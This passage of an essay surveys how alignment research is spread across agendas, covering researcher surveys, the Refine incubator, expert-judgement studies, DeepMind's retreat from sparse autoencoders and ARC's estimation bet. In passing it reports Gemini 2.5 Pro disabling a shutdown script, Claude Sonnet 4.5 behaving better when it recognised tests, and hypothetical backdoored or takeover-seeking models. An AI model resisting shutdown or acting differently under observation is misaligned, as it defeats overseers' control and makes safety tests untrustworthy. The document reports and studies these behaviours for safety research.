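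### What researchers thought of their own field

Seven years later, many alignment researchers doubted that the field had achieved this kind of coverage. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes the views of about 125 alignment researchers in spring 2024. The company, which does alignment research itself, recruited them mainly through posts on two online forums and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents took personality tests, rated their agreement with various statements on a five-point scale, and predicted how the community as a whole would answer.

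Survey respondents most often answered "somewhat disagree" when asked whether current research was on track to solve alignment before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. AE Studio now estimates that fewer than one in ten researchers believe today's methods will succeed in time. Respondents also generally disagreed that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Yet they were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected one another to be. These views are consistent, since someone can expect useful progress and still doubt that it will be enough.

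They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks), less enthusiastic about plans to have AI solve the problem, and least enthusiastic about theory. They also predicted this order accurately. So a researcher deciding whether to work on something less popular probably knows which broad directions are popular, even if she misjudges how pessimistic her colleagues are.

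AE Studio concluded that people should pursue more neglected approaches. It openly favours such approaches and expected its own to fall into the unpopular theory category. Its conclusion is plausible, but the survey answers alone don't establish it. A field that is behind might do better with more people on its existing agendas, or with more time. More than 60% of the respondents supported pausing or drastically slowing AI development.

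A reader who quit the survey halfway through suspected that it mostly reached junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. A representative of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, reported similar preferences among its applicants and mentors, so the preferences were probably not limited to the survey's respondents.

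In February 2026, 59 people invited to a meeting on existential risk answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. When they could choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14, well behind advocacy and policy. They may have thought it already had more support than the other fields, so the result doesn't show that they considered it unpromising. They disagreed about how well alignment was going. One critic estimated that the kind of people invited represent perhaps 30% of the thinking about AI safety, so the survey is a poor guide to the whole field.

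### Productive mistakes and the Refine incubator

Krakovna wanted variety so that somebody would be right. In 2022, Adam Shimi, a researcher at the alignment company Conjecture, argued that variety might also help even if everybody is wrong. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, he wrote that he would not bet on any current alignment proposal but wanted more work on many of them.

Shimi thought that research usually advances by salvaging parts of inadequate ideas. Copernicus's model of the planets, for example, at first predicted their positions less well than the ancient model it eventually replaced. Shimi called such ideas "productive mistakes", a phrase he took from the mathematician Goro Shimura's description of his friend Yutaka Taniyama, who made many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". Shimura and Taniyama's joint conjecture later led to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.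 Shimi doubted that developers would build AI modelled on the brain before other powerful systems, but he still valued Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI because Byrnes had found a robust way to apply results from neuroscience to alignment.

He also argued that any one way of looking at a problem reveals less and less new evidence over time. Ten copies of the best researcher would therefore probably learn less than ten good researchers who looked in different places.

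An agenda's chance of outright success matters much less if other people can use what researchers learn from its failure. Even a researcher who gives her agenda a 1% chance of success could then do valuable work. But others need access to what she learned, and MIRI's unpublished research after 2017 gave outsiders very little to use.

Shimi's readers raised good objections. One pointed out that plenty of worthless ideas also looked worthless at the start, so it would help to know what had distinguished the valuable ones at the time. The same reader worried that people who aim directly for variety may stop thinking carefully too early, and preferred variety to come from many people thinking hard about the problem. History may also be misleading, because an idea that fails at one task and later solves another counts as a success in the history of science, whereas alignment researchers need to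 solve a particular problem. Another reader noticed that nearly all the agendas rested on the assumption that the problem has a solution, and wanted at least a few people to try to prove that it doesn't.

Shimi then tried to produce new approaches deliberately. According to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), newcomers found theoretical alignment research hard to enter, and the available mentors mostly steered them towards a few existing directions. Conjecture responded by creating Refine, an incubator funded by the Long-Term Future Fund that ran from August to October 2022. It offered participants a little teaching and a lot of feedback on their own ideas, and its target was researchers with "radically different agendas".

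By Shimi's own count in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, none of the five participants met the target. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established ones. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly.

Refine had five participants, too few to show that its method doesn't work. If each had a one-in-five chance of developing a radically new agenda, which would be impressive for a three-month programme, all five would still fail about a third of the time. Shimi also assessed the results only a few weeks after the programme ended. All five participants said they had gained more from Refine than they would have from their alternatives, and together they published about 25 posts.

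Shimi attributed the result partly to how Conjecture recruited. It had advertised on websites and discussion groups used by people already interested in alignment, so it was unlikely to attract linguists or sociologists. People who have read the same essays are likely to share assumptions, even if they try to be original. Shimi also thought he should have put more weight on choosing people who could generate their own ideas and tolerate working alone, and should have taught them earlier why alignment is difficult.

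Refine ran no second cohort. Shimi came to doubt its aim of training people to find new directions, because this left them with the hard question of what would solve alignment. He had his own plan for tackling that question, through the history and philosophy of science, and chose to work on it instead. In a review of its first eight months, published at about the same time, Conjecture judged that this research had so far "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it".

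### When agreement is evidence

Refine's founders saw the small number of directions as a problem. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gave a more favourable explanation of why researchers come to work on the same problems. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano were all working on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where people's concepts come from. He called this "convergent evolution" because they had come from "extremely different directions". Wentworth had met similar problems in biology and economics. He compared research to a game in which players must look several moves ahead to find the main obstacle, and thought that people who stayed in the field longer tended to find the same one.

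If he was right, a newcomer who avoids that problem for the sake of variety may be avoiding the part that matters. How much the agreement shows depends on how it came about.

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain problem is the main obstacle to alignment. She thinks a researcher working independently would settle on it 30% of the time if it is the main obstacle, and 10% of the time if it isn't. She then learns that three researchers have settled on it.

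| How the three came to agree | Her new credence |
|---|---|
| All three reached it independently | 75% |
| They reached it separately, but an influence they shared made each 10 points likelier to choose it, right or wrong | 47% |
| One reached it independently and two copied | 25% |
| All three reached it independently, but nine others independently chose different problems | 24% |

Wentworth's case partly fits several rows. He told AXRP that he had read Yudkowsky's essays known as "the sequences" at college, followed MIRI's work for years and attended its summer programme in 2019. He said that many people with similar exposure, including MIRI employees, had not come to share his views. This makes it less likely that he merely copied those views from others, but the disagreement is also evidence, as the bottom row shows. He suggested that most of those who disagreed had not yet thought far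 enough ahead. That may be true, but long-serving researchers may also agree because people who disagreed were more likely to leave.

Agreement is most convincing when people reached it before they knew of one another's work and can give different reasons for it. It is less convincing when they had the same teachers, or when grants and jobs go to people who agree. Some researchers who wrote comments for AE Studio described their community as small, insular and too influenced by a few leading thinkers, which is a reason to suspect that some of its agreement is copied.

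Even independent agreement should only make a researcher more confident that a direction is right, and each person who joins leaves less for the next one to add. Three people are too few to crowd a problem, and they can agree on what it is while trying to solve it under different assumptions. Wentworth's argument therefore supports taking a shared problem seriously, but it gives little reason to put everyone on one method.

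### How well anyone can judge a proposal

All of this advice requires people to judge ideas before anyone has tested them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often safety researchers agree when they do this. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

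Baig and his co-authors checked how reliable a researcher's preferences were by comparing them with those of the two people in the other pair. Choosing by coin toss would produce 50% agreement.

| Judgements | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Only those made with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 comparisons in the final test | 77% |

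Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where someone was strongly confident afterward. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The 77% is therefore an estimate for relatively clear cases, and experts would agree less often about a typical pair.

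The scores show how much the researchers agreed, but not whether they were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to find out which were better. Each researcher had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals alone, or six minutes per proposal, and a commenter on the Anthropic Fellows Program's *TASTE* post doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. People who spend weeks on a decision may do better. The result is still a reason to be wary of quick reviews and a little suspicious of broad agreement about research directions. Experts who judged separately rarely agreed about individual proposals, so some of their agreement about larger questions may come from talking to one another.

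AI models did worse. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance. Fable 5 scored 69% when the two proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. General ability was not enough, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models at the time on broad tests of carrying out tasks independently.

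This weakness is surprising because models are now very good at other parts of research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models designed experiments to solve a fixed problem. The best model needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same score. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found something similar in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to choose better questions.

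A model that predicted experts' choices perfectly would still be of limited use for finding approaches they neglect, because its predictions would leave out the same approaches. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation. It scored models' proposals by their resemblance to work that researchers went on to publish, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would get a low score. The models matched the broad directions of that work well but did far worse on concrete approaches.

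### What poor judgement means for spreading bets

When a funder can't tell which proposals are best, whether she should spread her money across them depends on what a small grant can achieve. Suppose two projects apply and she can pay for only one in full. One would be worth 10 units and the other 4, but she doesn't know which is which. If half the funding buys 60% of a project's value, splitting the money yields 8.4 units, compared with an average of 7 from picking one project at random.

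| Her decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Fund the choice of a judge who is right 77% of the time | 8.6 |
| Fund the choice of a judge who is right 53% of the time | 7.2 |
| Toss a coin and fund the winner | 7.0 |
| Split the money equally | 8.4 |

She should rely only on the better judge. The dividing line is about 73% accuracy. But some projects need a minimum team or expensive equipment. If half the money bought only 40% of each project's value, splitting it would be worth 5.6, and she would do better to toss a coin and fund one project fully.

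In 2017, Krakovna mentioned the idea of a lottery among proposals that had passed a quality check. The TASTE results fit that idea quite well. Reviewers seem able to recognise some large differences in quality, so they can remove the weakest proposals, but they have little basis for ranking the rest. They could also ask which assumptions each proposal depends on. This may be easier than predicting success, and it would stop a funder from counting ten proposals that depend on the same assumptions as ten separate bets.

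### Where the people and money are

Most alignment researchers have not spread out in this way. Arb Research listed more than 500 people under one agenda, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, see what goes wrong and adjust it again. This approach depends on developers being able to notice and correct mistakes in time. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, defends that assumption in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, arguing that models have improved gradually enough for developers to improve their safeguards along with them.

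If Leike is right, the approaches that attract the most researchers are roughly the right ones. But many of these methods could fail at once if a model eventually hides its faults too well, or becomes dangerous too quickly for anyone to correct it. That risk is a reason for some new researchers to work on other approaches, even if Leike is probably right.

Money alone may not draw researchers to new approaches. In their memos, people at the February 2026 meeting broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than funding. One respondent complained that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies. Funders can still make matters worse by asking for too much evidence in advance. In 2024 the MATS representative thought that funders set a high bar for speculative research into new approaches, which by its nature has few results to show.

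Public funders have also tried to recruit from outside alignment. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million and invited proposals from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. Refine's advertisements had missed people from fields like these. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, £15 million pays for 100 years of work, a fifth of what 500 people do in one year. That is a small addition to the largest agenda, but it would greatly expand one with three people. Many of the newcomers will first need time to learn which obstacles have stopped other researchers, and Shimi thought Refine had left this too late.

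## Google DeepMind's retreat from full reverse-engineering

New approaches need researchers, and some of those researchers must come from agendas that have disappointed. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped pursuing near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team changed its mind. Some people replied that the team was giving up too soon, and others that it had taken too long.

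### What the team had hoped to do

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations and passes them through many layers. Each layer transforms them using weights, which are numbers learned in training. Developers can read all of these numbers, but reading them isn't enough to understand why the model gives a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from its activations and weights.

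Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, describes the parts of such an explanation in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. A feature is something the network detects in its input, such as a curve or a car. A circuit is a combination of features and the weights that connect them. The ambitious goal was to identify nearly all of a network's features and circuits, which would be a little like recovering a program's source code. Researchers might then find a hidden goal in a model that had behaved perfectly in every test.

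One obstacle is superposition. Models seem to represent many more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described solving superposition as the foundation for the rest of the field's work.

Sparse autoencoders looked like a solution. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training minimises:

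**loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀**

Here x is the original list, x̂ is the rebuilt one and z is the long list in between. The first term measures the rebuilding error, the second counts the nonzero entries of z, and λ sets how much the second term matters. Researchers hoped that each entry of z, called a latent, would correspond to one understandable concept. If so, they could see which concepts a model was using by checking which latents were active, or change its behaviour by setting a latent to a different value.

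### Better scores and little knowledge

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It judged new designs by how accurately they rebuilt the activations for a given number of active latents, and the designs improved by this measure. But the team could not say how much error was acceptable, or what a smaller error would let anyone do. Anthropic researchers had popularised the method in October 2023, and Nanda's team felt it learned little over the next six months about whether the method would work.

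Google DeepMind learned far more when it compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on a useful task. One such task was unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model without damaging the rest. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) used 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for one model. In a promising first trial, they set a latent that was active on text about evolution to about −20 wherever it was active. The model switched to a wrong answer on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, with little damage elsewhere. Setting the latent to zero had no noticeable effect. Changing ten or more latents to remove more knowledge caused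 side effects at least as large as those of an existing retraining method.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested two other uses on hundreds of concepts: detecting whether a text contains a concept, and steering a model to bring the concept into its answers. One of the rival methods simply subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

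| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Light fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, with the latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

A month later, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 113 datasets. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, for tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. They then tested whether adding a probe based on latents to a toolkit of five standard kinds improved results. On average it did not, even when data were scarce or many labels were wrong. Some early successes also depended on weak baselines. On 60 of the datasets, probes that combined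 latents from the whole text won 19.6% of the time against ordinary probes that read only the last word or word fragment. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Nanda's team ran its own test, reported by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues in 2025, on detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The team expected that a probe using only a few understandable latents would not rely on accidental patterns in its training data and so would work better on new kinds of request. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary probe scored above 0.999 on the new data, where 1 is perfect. Contrary to the team's prediction, probes using about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse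 on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Kantamneni and colleagues had found one way this can happen. A latent that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when they translated the text into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase.

Smith and colleagues did find the latents useful for checking data. Through one latent, they discovered that only their harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected this before the main test, and the correction probably helped the ordinary probe too. They then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

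### How much four failures show

The four studies are not fully independent. Nanda was the senior author of the study of 113 datasets, and Arthur Conmy worked on both the unlearning study and the team's own test. All four relied at least partly on a collection of autoencoders that DeepMind had published for Google's Gemma models, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a model from another company. Kantamneni and colleagues also write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win", so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for the results.

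Suppose someone has 50% credence that sparse autoencoders will transform interpretability. She expects them to beat simpler methods in 60% of such tests if they will, and in 15% if they won't. Four independent failures should lower her credence to about 5%. If the tests share tools, so that the four failures are only as informative as two independent ones, it should fall to 18%. A smaller reconstruction error would have been much weaker evidence. If she thought such an improvement was 95% likely if sparse autoencoders will transform the field and 90% likely if they won't, learning of it would raise her credence only from 50% to 51%.

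### Proxy tasks

Nanda's team now recommends choosing a "proxy task" for each project, which is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal that matters for future ones. The team judges a proxy task by whether success at it would make a researcher believe she was closer to the goal. Reconstruction error did not meet this criterion, because nobody knew what a better score implied.

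The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared to misbehave in 0% of the company's alignment tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers wanted to stop future models from behaving differently under test, and used Sonnet 4.5 as a stand-in for them. They found a direction in its activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, after which the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. Nanda's team doubts that the subtraction itself caused the misbehaviour, but thinks researchers must check whether it could have.

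The team also advises trying the simplest method first. To find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, they read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations.

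A researcher can start a project without a task, explore out of curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would show whether she has discovered anything. The task can be as simple as predicting what a change to the model will do. If she can't find one, she can extend the period once.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that recognises only phrases such as "I should lie now" could pass a test but miss a careful liar. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which supports the team's change of course, warns that the harder researchers optimise for a task, the further it drifts from the real goal. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that calls for pragmatic work will not settle which methods work until someone formally defines "concrete task".

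### A claim about the next researcher

Nanda's team described full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and agreed that some fraction of the field should ideally do open-ended science. It did not call for ambitious work to stop, but argued that one more researcher would now do more good in pragmatic work. In terms of the earlier formula, Δp, the amount she adds to an agenda's chance of success, would now be larger there.

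Ambitious work may still achieve more if it succeeds. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that only ambitious interpretability could "flip the alignment game-board", for example by guaranteeing that a model honestly reports its beliefs. Someone could accept this and still move to pragmatic work if enough people were already working towards such a guarantee.

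The team's case is weakest on whether enough people are already trying full reverse-engineering. It believes that researchers favour curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, but admits that it is hard to tell whether reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. A count of who works on what would help more here than another argument about feasibility. The case also depends partly on timing, because the team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives special weight to the possibility of very powerful AI in two to five. Someone who expects such AI later has more reason to stay with the ambitious agenda.

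### Whether breakthroughs can be planned

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments on Google DeepMind's post that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries. He thought it nearly impossible to predict how the greatest breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. To him, much of the field seemed to have given up on understanding intelligence, and newcomers might never learn that anyone had tried.

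Rohin Shah, a co-author of the team's report on sparse autoencoders, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world is incremental. He also thought Ngo was assuming, without saying so, that incremental work cannot do much to reduce the danger. Ngo clarified that he thought engineering without principled understanding can easily do harm and helps only if people are lucky, but that he was not predicting disaster if no deep theory was found.

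Neither appeal to history settles much. Ngo's argument, like Soares's defence of MIRI's agent-design research, relies on famous successes. Shah's point may be true only because most people do incremental work. If 95% of researchers did incremental work and produced 80% of the progress, the other 5% would still be nearly five times as productive per person. Curiosity-driven work on neural networks has had some practical results. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives the example of "induction heads", a mechanism inside language models whose discovery led to better designs for another type of model.

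Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI, and had therefore contributed to the danger that alignment researchers are trying to reduce. So an unplanned discovery can be important and still increase that danger.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, takes a middle course. One of its projects began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, and the researchers explored it for a month or two without a clear goal. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, and only then asked whether strengthening it would make the model harder to jailbreak. Lindsey thinks the project might have failed if they had started from a task. Nanda's team replies that Lindsey's researchers have unusually good judgement and early access to models that hardly anyone has examined, so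 they are likely to find something interesting wherever they look. On this view, a long search is easier to justify on a rich, unexplored subject than on a small model that many people have already studied.

### Too many people or the wrong test

Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, thanked Nanda for changing course publicly but thought the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". He complained that the approach had been "so dominant for years" and blamed excessive reverence for Olah.

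His complaint about concentration has some support. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had put too much effort into sparse autoencoders, and an outsider asking for advice in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* guessed that they made up half of mechanistic interpretability. Both are impressions rather than counts. The claim of foresight is weaker, because Hendrycks had been sceptical of interpretability as a whole, and the four studies tested only one technique within it. But putting too much effort into sparse autoencoders would have been a mistake even if they had been likely to succeed.

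Others worried that the new approach would crowd out understanding. In the 2026 post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh describes two ways to judge research, by what it teaches researchers about a model and by whether it improves a chosen result. Examining a model's internals takes extra work, but pragmatic researchers must compete with people who simply write a better prompt. Yogesh expects the second measure to take over, so that the surviving projects are those that outperform prompting, whether or not they explain anything.

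His example is a method Anthropic announced in May 2026 for training a language model to translate activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic warned that the translations might describe things that are not in the activations. A safety team could then wrongly believe that a model had noticed a test. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* makes a related objection to probes for deception. It argues that researchers who skip the work of understanding a model must do it later, when they check whether the probe can be trusted.

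Nanda's team's partial answer was to choose tasks that require understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues to find it. Sparse autoencoders helped with this open-ended search, even though they lost to other methods when researchers already knew what they were looking for. But Yogesh's worry is about the whole field's habits, which one team can't change by choosing its own tasks well. If funders and reviewers mainly reward methods that outperform prompting, they will discourage work whose benefits would come later.

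### The case for staying ambitious

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* a few days after the DeepMind announcement. He compared pragmatic work to debugging with print statements, each of which gives only a small clue, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several false assumptions at once. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working, which matters because future AI may be very different from today's.

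Gao disagreed that ambitious work lacks good tests. Researchers can replace everything outside a proposed circuit with average values and see whether the model still does the same thing. In 2022, a well-known study explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen components, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they trained new models to have few connections, whereas the earlier researchers explained an existing model. Gao thinks his team's methods can probably be extended to existing models. He acknowledged that full understanding might be impossible, but defended the work as a big bet that would be very valuable if it succeeded.

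A sceptic replied that no one could hold every detail of a large model in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to rule out a hidden structure anywhere in the network that changed the answer. The sceptic saw little reason to call the work ambitious if Gao wanted only better explanations than other methods provide, but still wanted the field to pursue it as one of several approaches. Another commenter gave a stronger reason to continue. If developers use a warning signal to train or select models, they may get models whose problems the signal misses. A deeper explanation might be harder to evade and would help developers correct the cause.

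Later results have not clearly favoured either side. In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebutted AxBench. They matched latents to topics using the tags people put on online forum posts, and kept the 50 best matches in each forum. Steering with these latents worked almost as well as light fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. This shows that poor labels had hidden some good latents, but because the study kept only the best matches, it leaves open whether a researcher could find a good latent for whichever concept she needs. Research on unlearning with sparse autoencoders also continues, for example in *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

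*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is less encouraging. It describes a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found signs of social emotion. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Pragmatic researchers who use probes therefore have the same reason to be careful as researchers who use sparse autoencoders.

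### Telling a slow agenda from a failing one

An agenda that needs more time and one that will never work can both progress slowly, which is a problem for Laudan's rule of pursuing whatever is progressing fastest. A better sign is whether progress on an agenda's own measures carries over to tests that its critics would accept. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight sparse autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs reconstructed activations more accurately but were only slightly better for probing, by a margin small enough to be chance. Either result alone could describe a young method that was still improving, but together they suggest that researchers had been improving reconstruction accuracy when it did not matter much.

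Failed predictions are also informative if researchers decide beforehand what a failure would mean. After their test, Smith and colleagues became unsure whether even a perfect sparse autoencoder should have beaten an ordinary probe, because "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. The doubt is reasonable, but someone determined to defend the method could raise a similar one after every failure.

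A third sign is whether known faults shrink when people work on them, and the evidence on this was mixed. Nanda's team saw no indication that the remaining error in reconstructing activations would disappear, but a modest change to the training method had greatly reduced another fault. Smith and colleagues found it extremely hard to tell which faults were fundamental. Given this doubt, it made sense to cut back and keep using the tool where it worked well.

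The two-week limit is much too short for judging an agenda. Suppose a sound idea has a 50% chance of producing an encouraging result in any two-week period. A researcher who allows one two-week extension will wrongly drop it 25% of the time, which may be acceptable if it lets her drop bad ideas quickly. If the chance is 10%, as it might be for a deep problem, she will wrongly drop it 81% of the time. Nanda's team allows longer periods when experiments are slow, and allows researchers to try several approaches to a problem before leaving it.

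Gao's agenda would need a stopping rule measured in years. He reports that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised. Such tests leave plenty of room for improvement, but they can't show whether anyone is getting closer while the scores stay at zero. The shrinking circuits are more informative, and a natural next test is whether the same methods can explain a behaviour in an existing model that wasn't trained to be easy to understand. He could name a date by which he expects them to succeed, and say what he would do if they didn't.

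One team's reasons for leaving an agenda don't necessarily apply to other teams. If every group had read the same four studies and switched at once, nobody would have been left to discover that better labels improve steering. For now, Gao is continuing this work at OpenAI, and the Alignment Research Center is pursuing a related agenda and has publicly stated its odds of success.

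## The Alignment Research Center's 10% bet

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that, like Leo Gao's team, wants to explain everything a neural network has learned. Algorithms would use these explanations to calculate how often the network would do something catastrophic. ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read the explanations, which could be as large as the network itself. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), Paul Christiano explains why he came back to lead this work, although he gives it only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals. He includes enough figures for others to check much of his reasoning.

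### Estimating behaviour without running the model

Developers usually estimate how often a model misbehaves by sampling, which means running it on many inputs and counting the failures. This is impractical for very rare events. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a catastrophe that occurs only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. A developer would have to try about 10¹⁸ inputs to see one catastrophe. If she knew about the three conditions, she could estimate the frequency of each with about a million inputs and multiply the results. Sampling also misses behaviour that cannot occur during testing. In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

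ARC therefore wants "mechanistic" estimates, which follow from a network's structure and don't rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a program has a million possible inputs and outputs 1 on all of the hundred that somebody tries. Sampling would suggest that it always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator that started from an estimated average of zero would, without an explanation for the hundred results, raise its estimate only to 0.0001. That would be far too low if the program does always output 1, but the estimator could give the right answer once it had an explanation. The same caution would prevent it from treating a model as safe just because the model had behaved well in tests.

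Mike Winer, an ARC researcher, describes the whole plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. During a model's training, a second process would record each new structure as it formed in the weights. An estimator would use these records to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. Developers could then train the model to lower that probability, even if nobody had ever seen the model misbehave.

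Christiano uses a chess-playing network to explain what the estimator could detect. Its estimate of the network's chance of winning would fall in games where the network wasn't trying to win, although it would never report the lack of trying itself. The estimate would fall because the explanation would have to include whatever normally makes trying lead to victory. Similarly, developers could use the estimator to predict how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong, and that probability should jump when a model began an attempt to take over.

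### The two bets

Christiano's first bet is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. For example, someone might expect a search algorithm to work 1% of the time but find that it works 99%. In essentially every such case, he says, people have eventually understood why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this idea the "no coincidence principle".

ARC has a more precise version, the "matching sampling principle". If someone runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, of roughly the network's own size or less, that would let a mechanistic estimator do at least as well in about the same computing time:

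**expected squared error ≤ variance / N**

An explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC requires the estimator to perform this well on average over randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC expects an estimator that always at least matched sampling to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they contain so much structure.

The second bet is that finding these explanations won't take too much computing. ARC hopes that finding one would take about as much as training the network, so a developer who used the method would need roughly twice as much in total. Christiano argues from the history of mathematics, in which people have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably managed to explain them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena in networks, so it might find their explanations too.

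Christiano considers the first bet very likely to be right but gives the second less than a 50% chance. Even if ARC wins both, it could miss its most ambitious goals, which include explaining models trained on real-world data and answering questions that can't be answered by sampling. It also has to reach those goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the two bets had chances of 90% and 40%, ARC would have a 36% chance of winning both. It would then need about a 28% chance of reaching its goals in time to match his overall estimate of 10%.

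### From a 10% chance to a small cut in risk

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current size, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He doesn't explain how he got from 10% to this figure, but a reconstruction with invented values shows roughly what he must believe.

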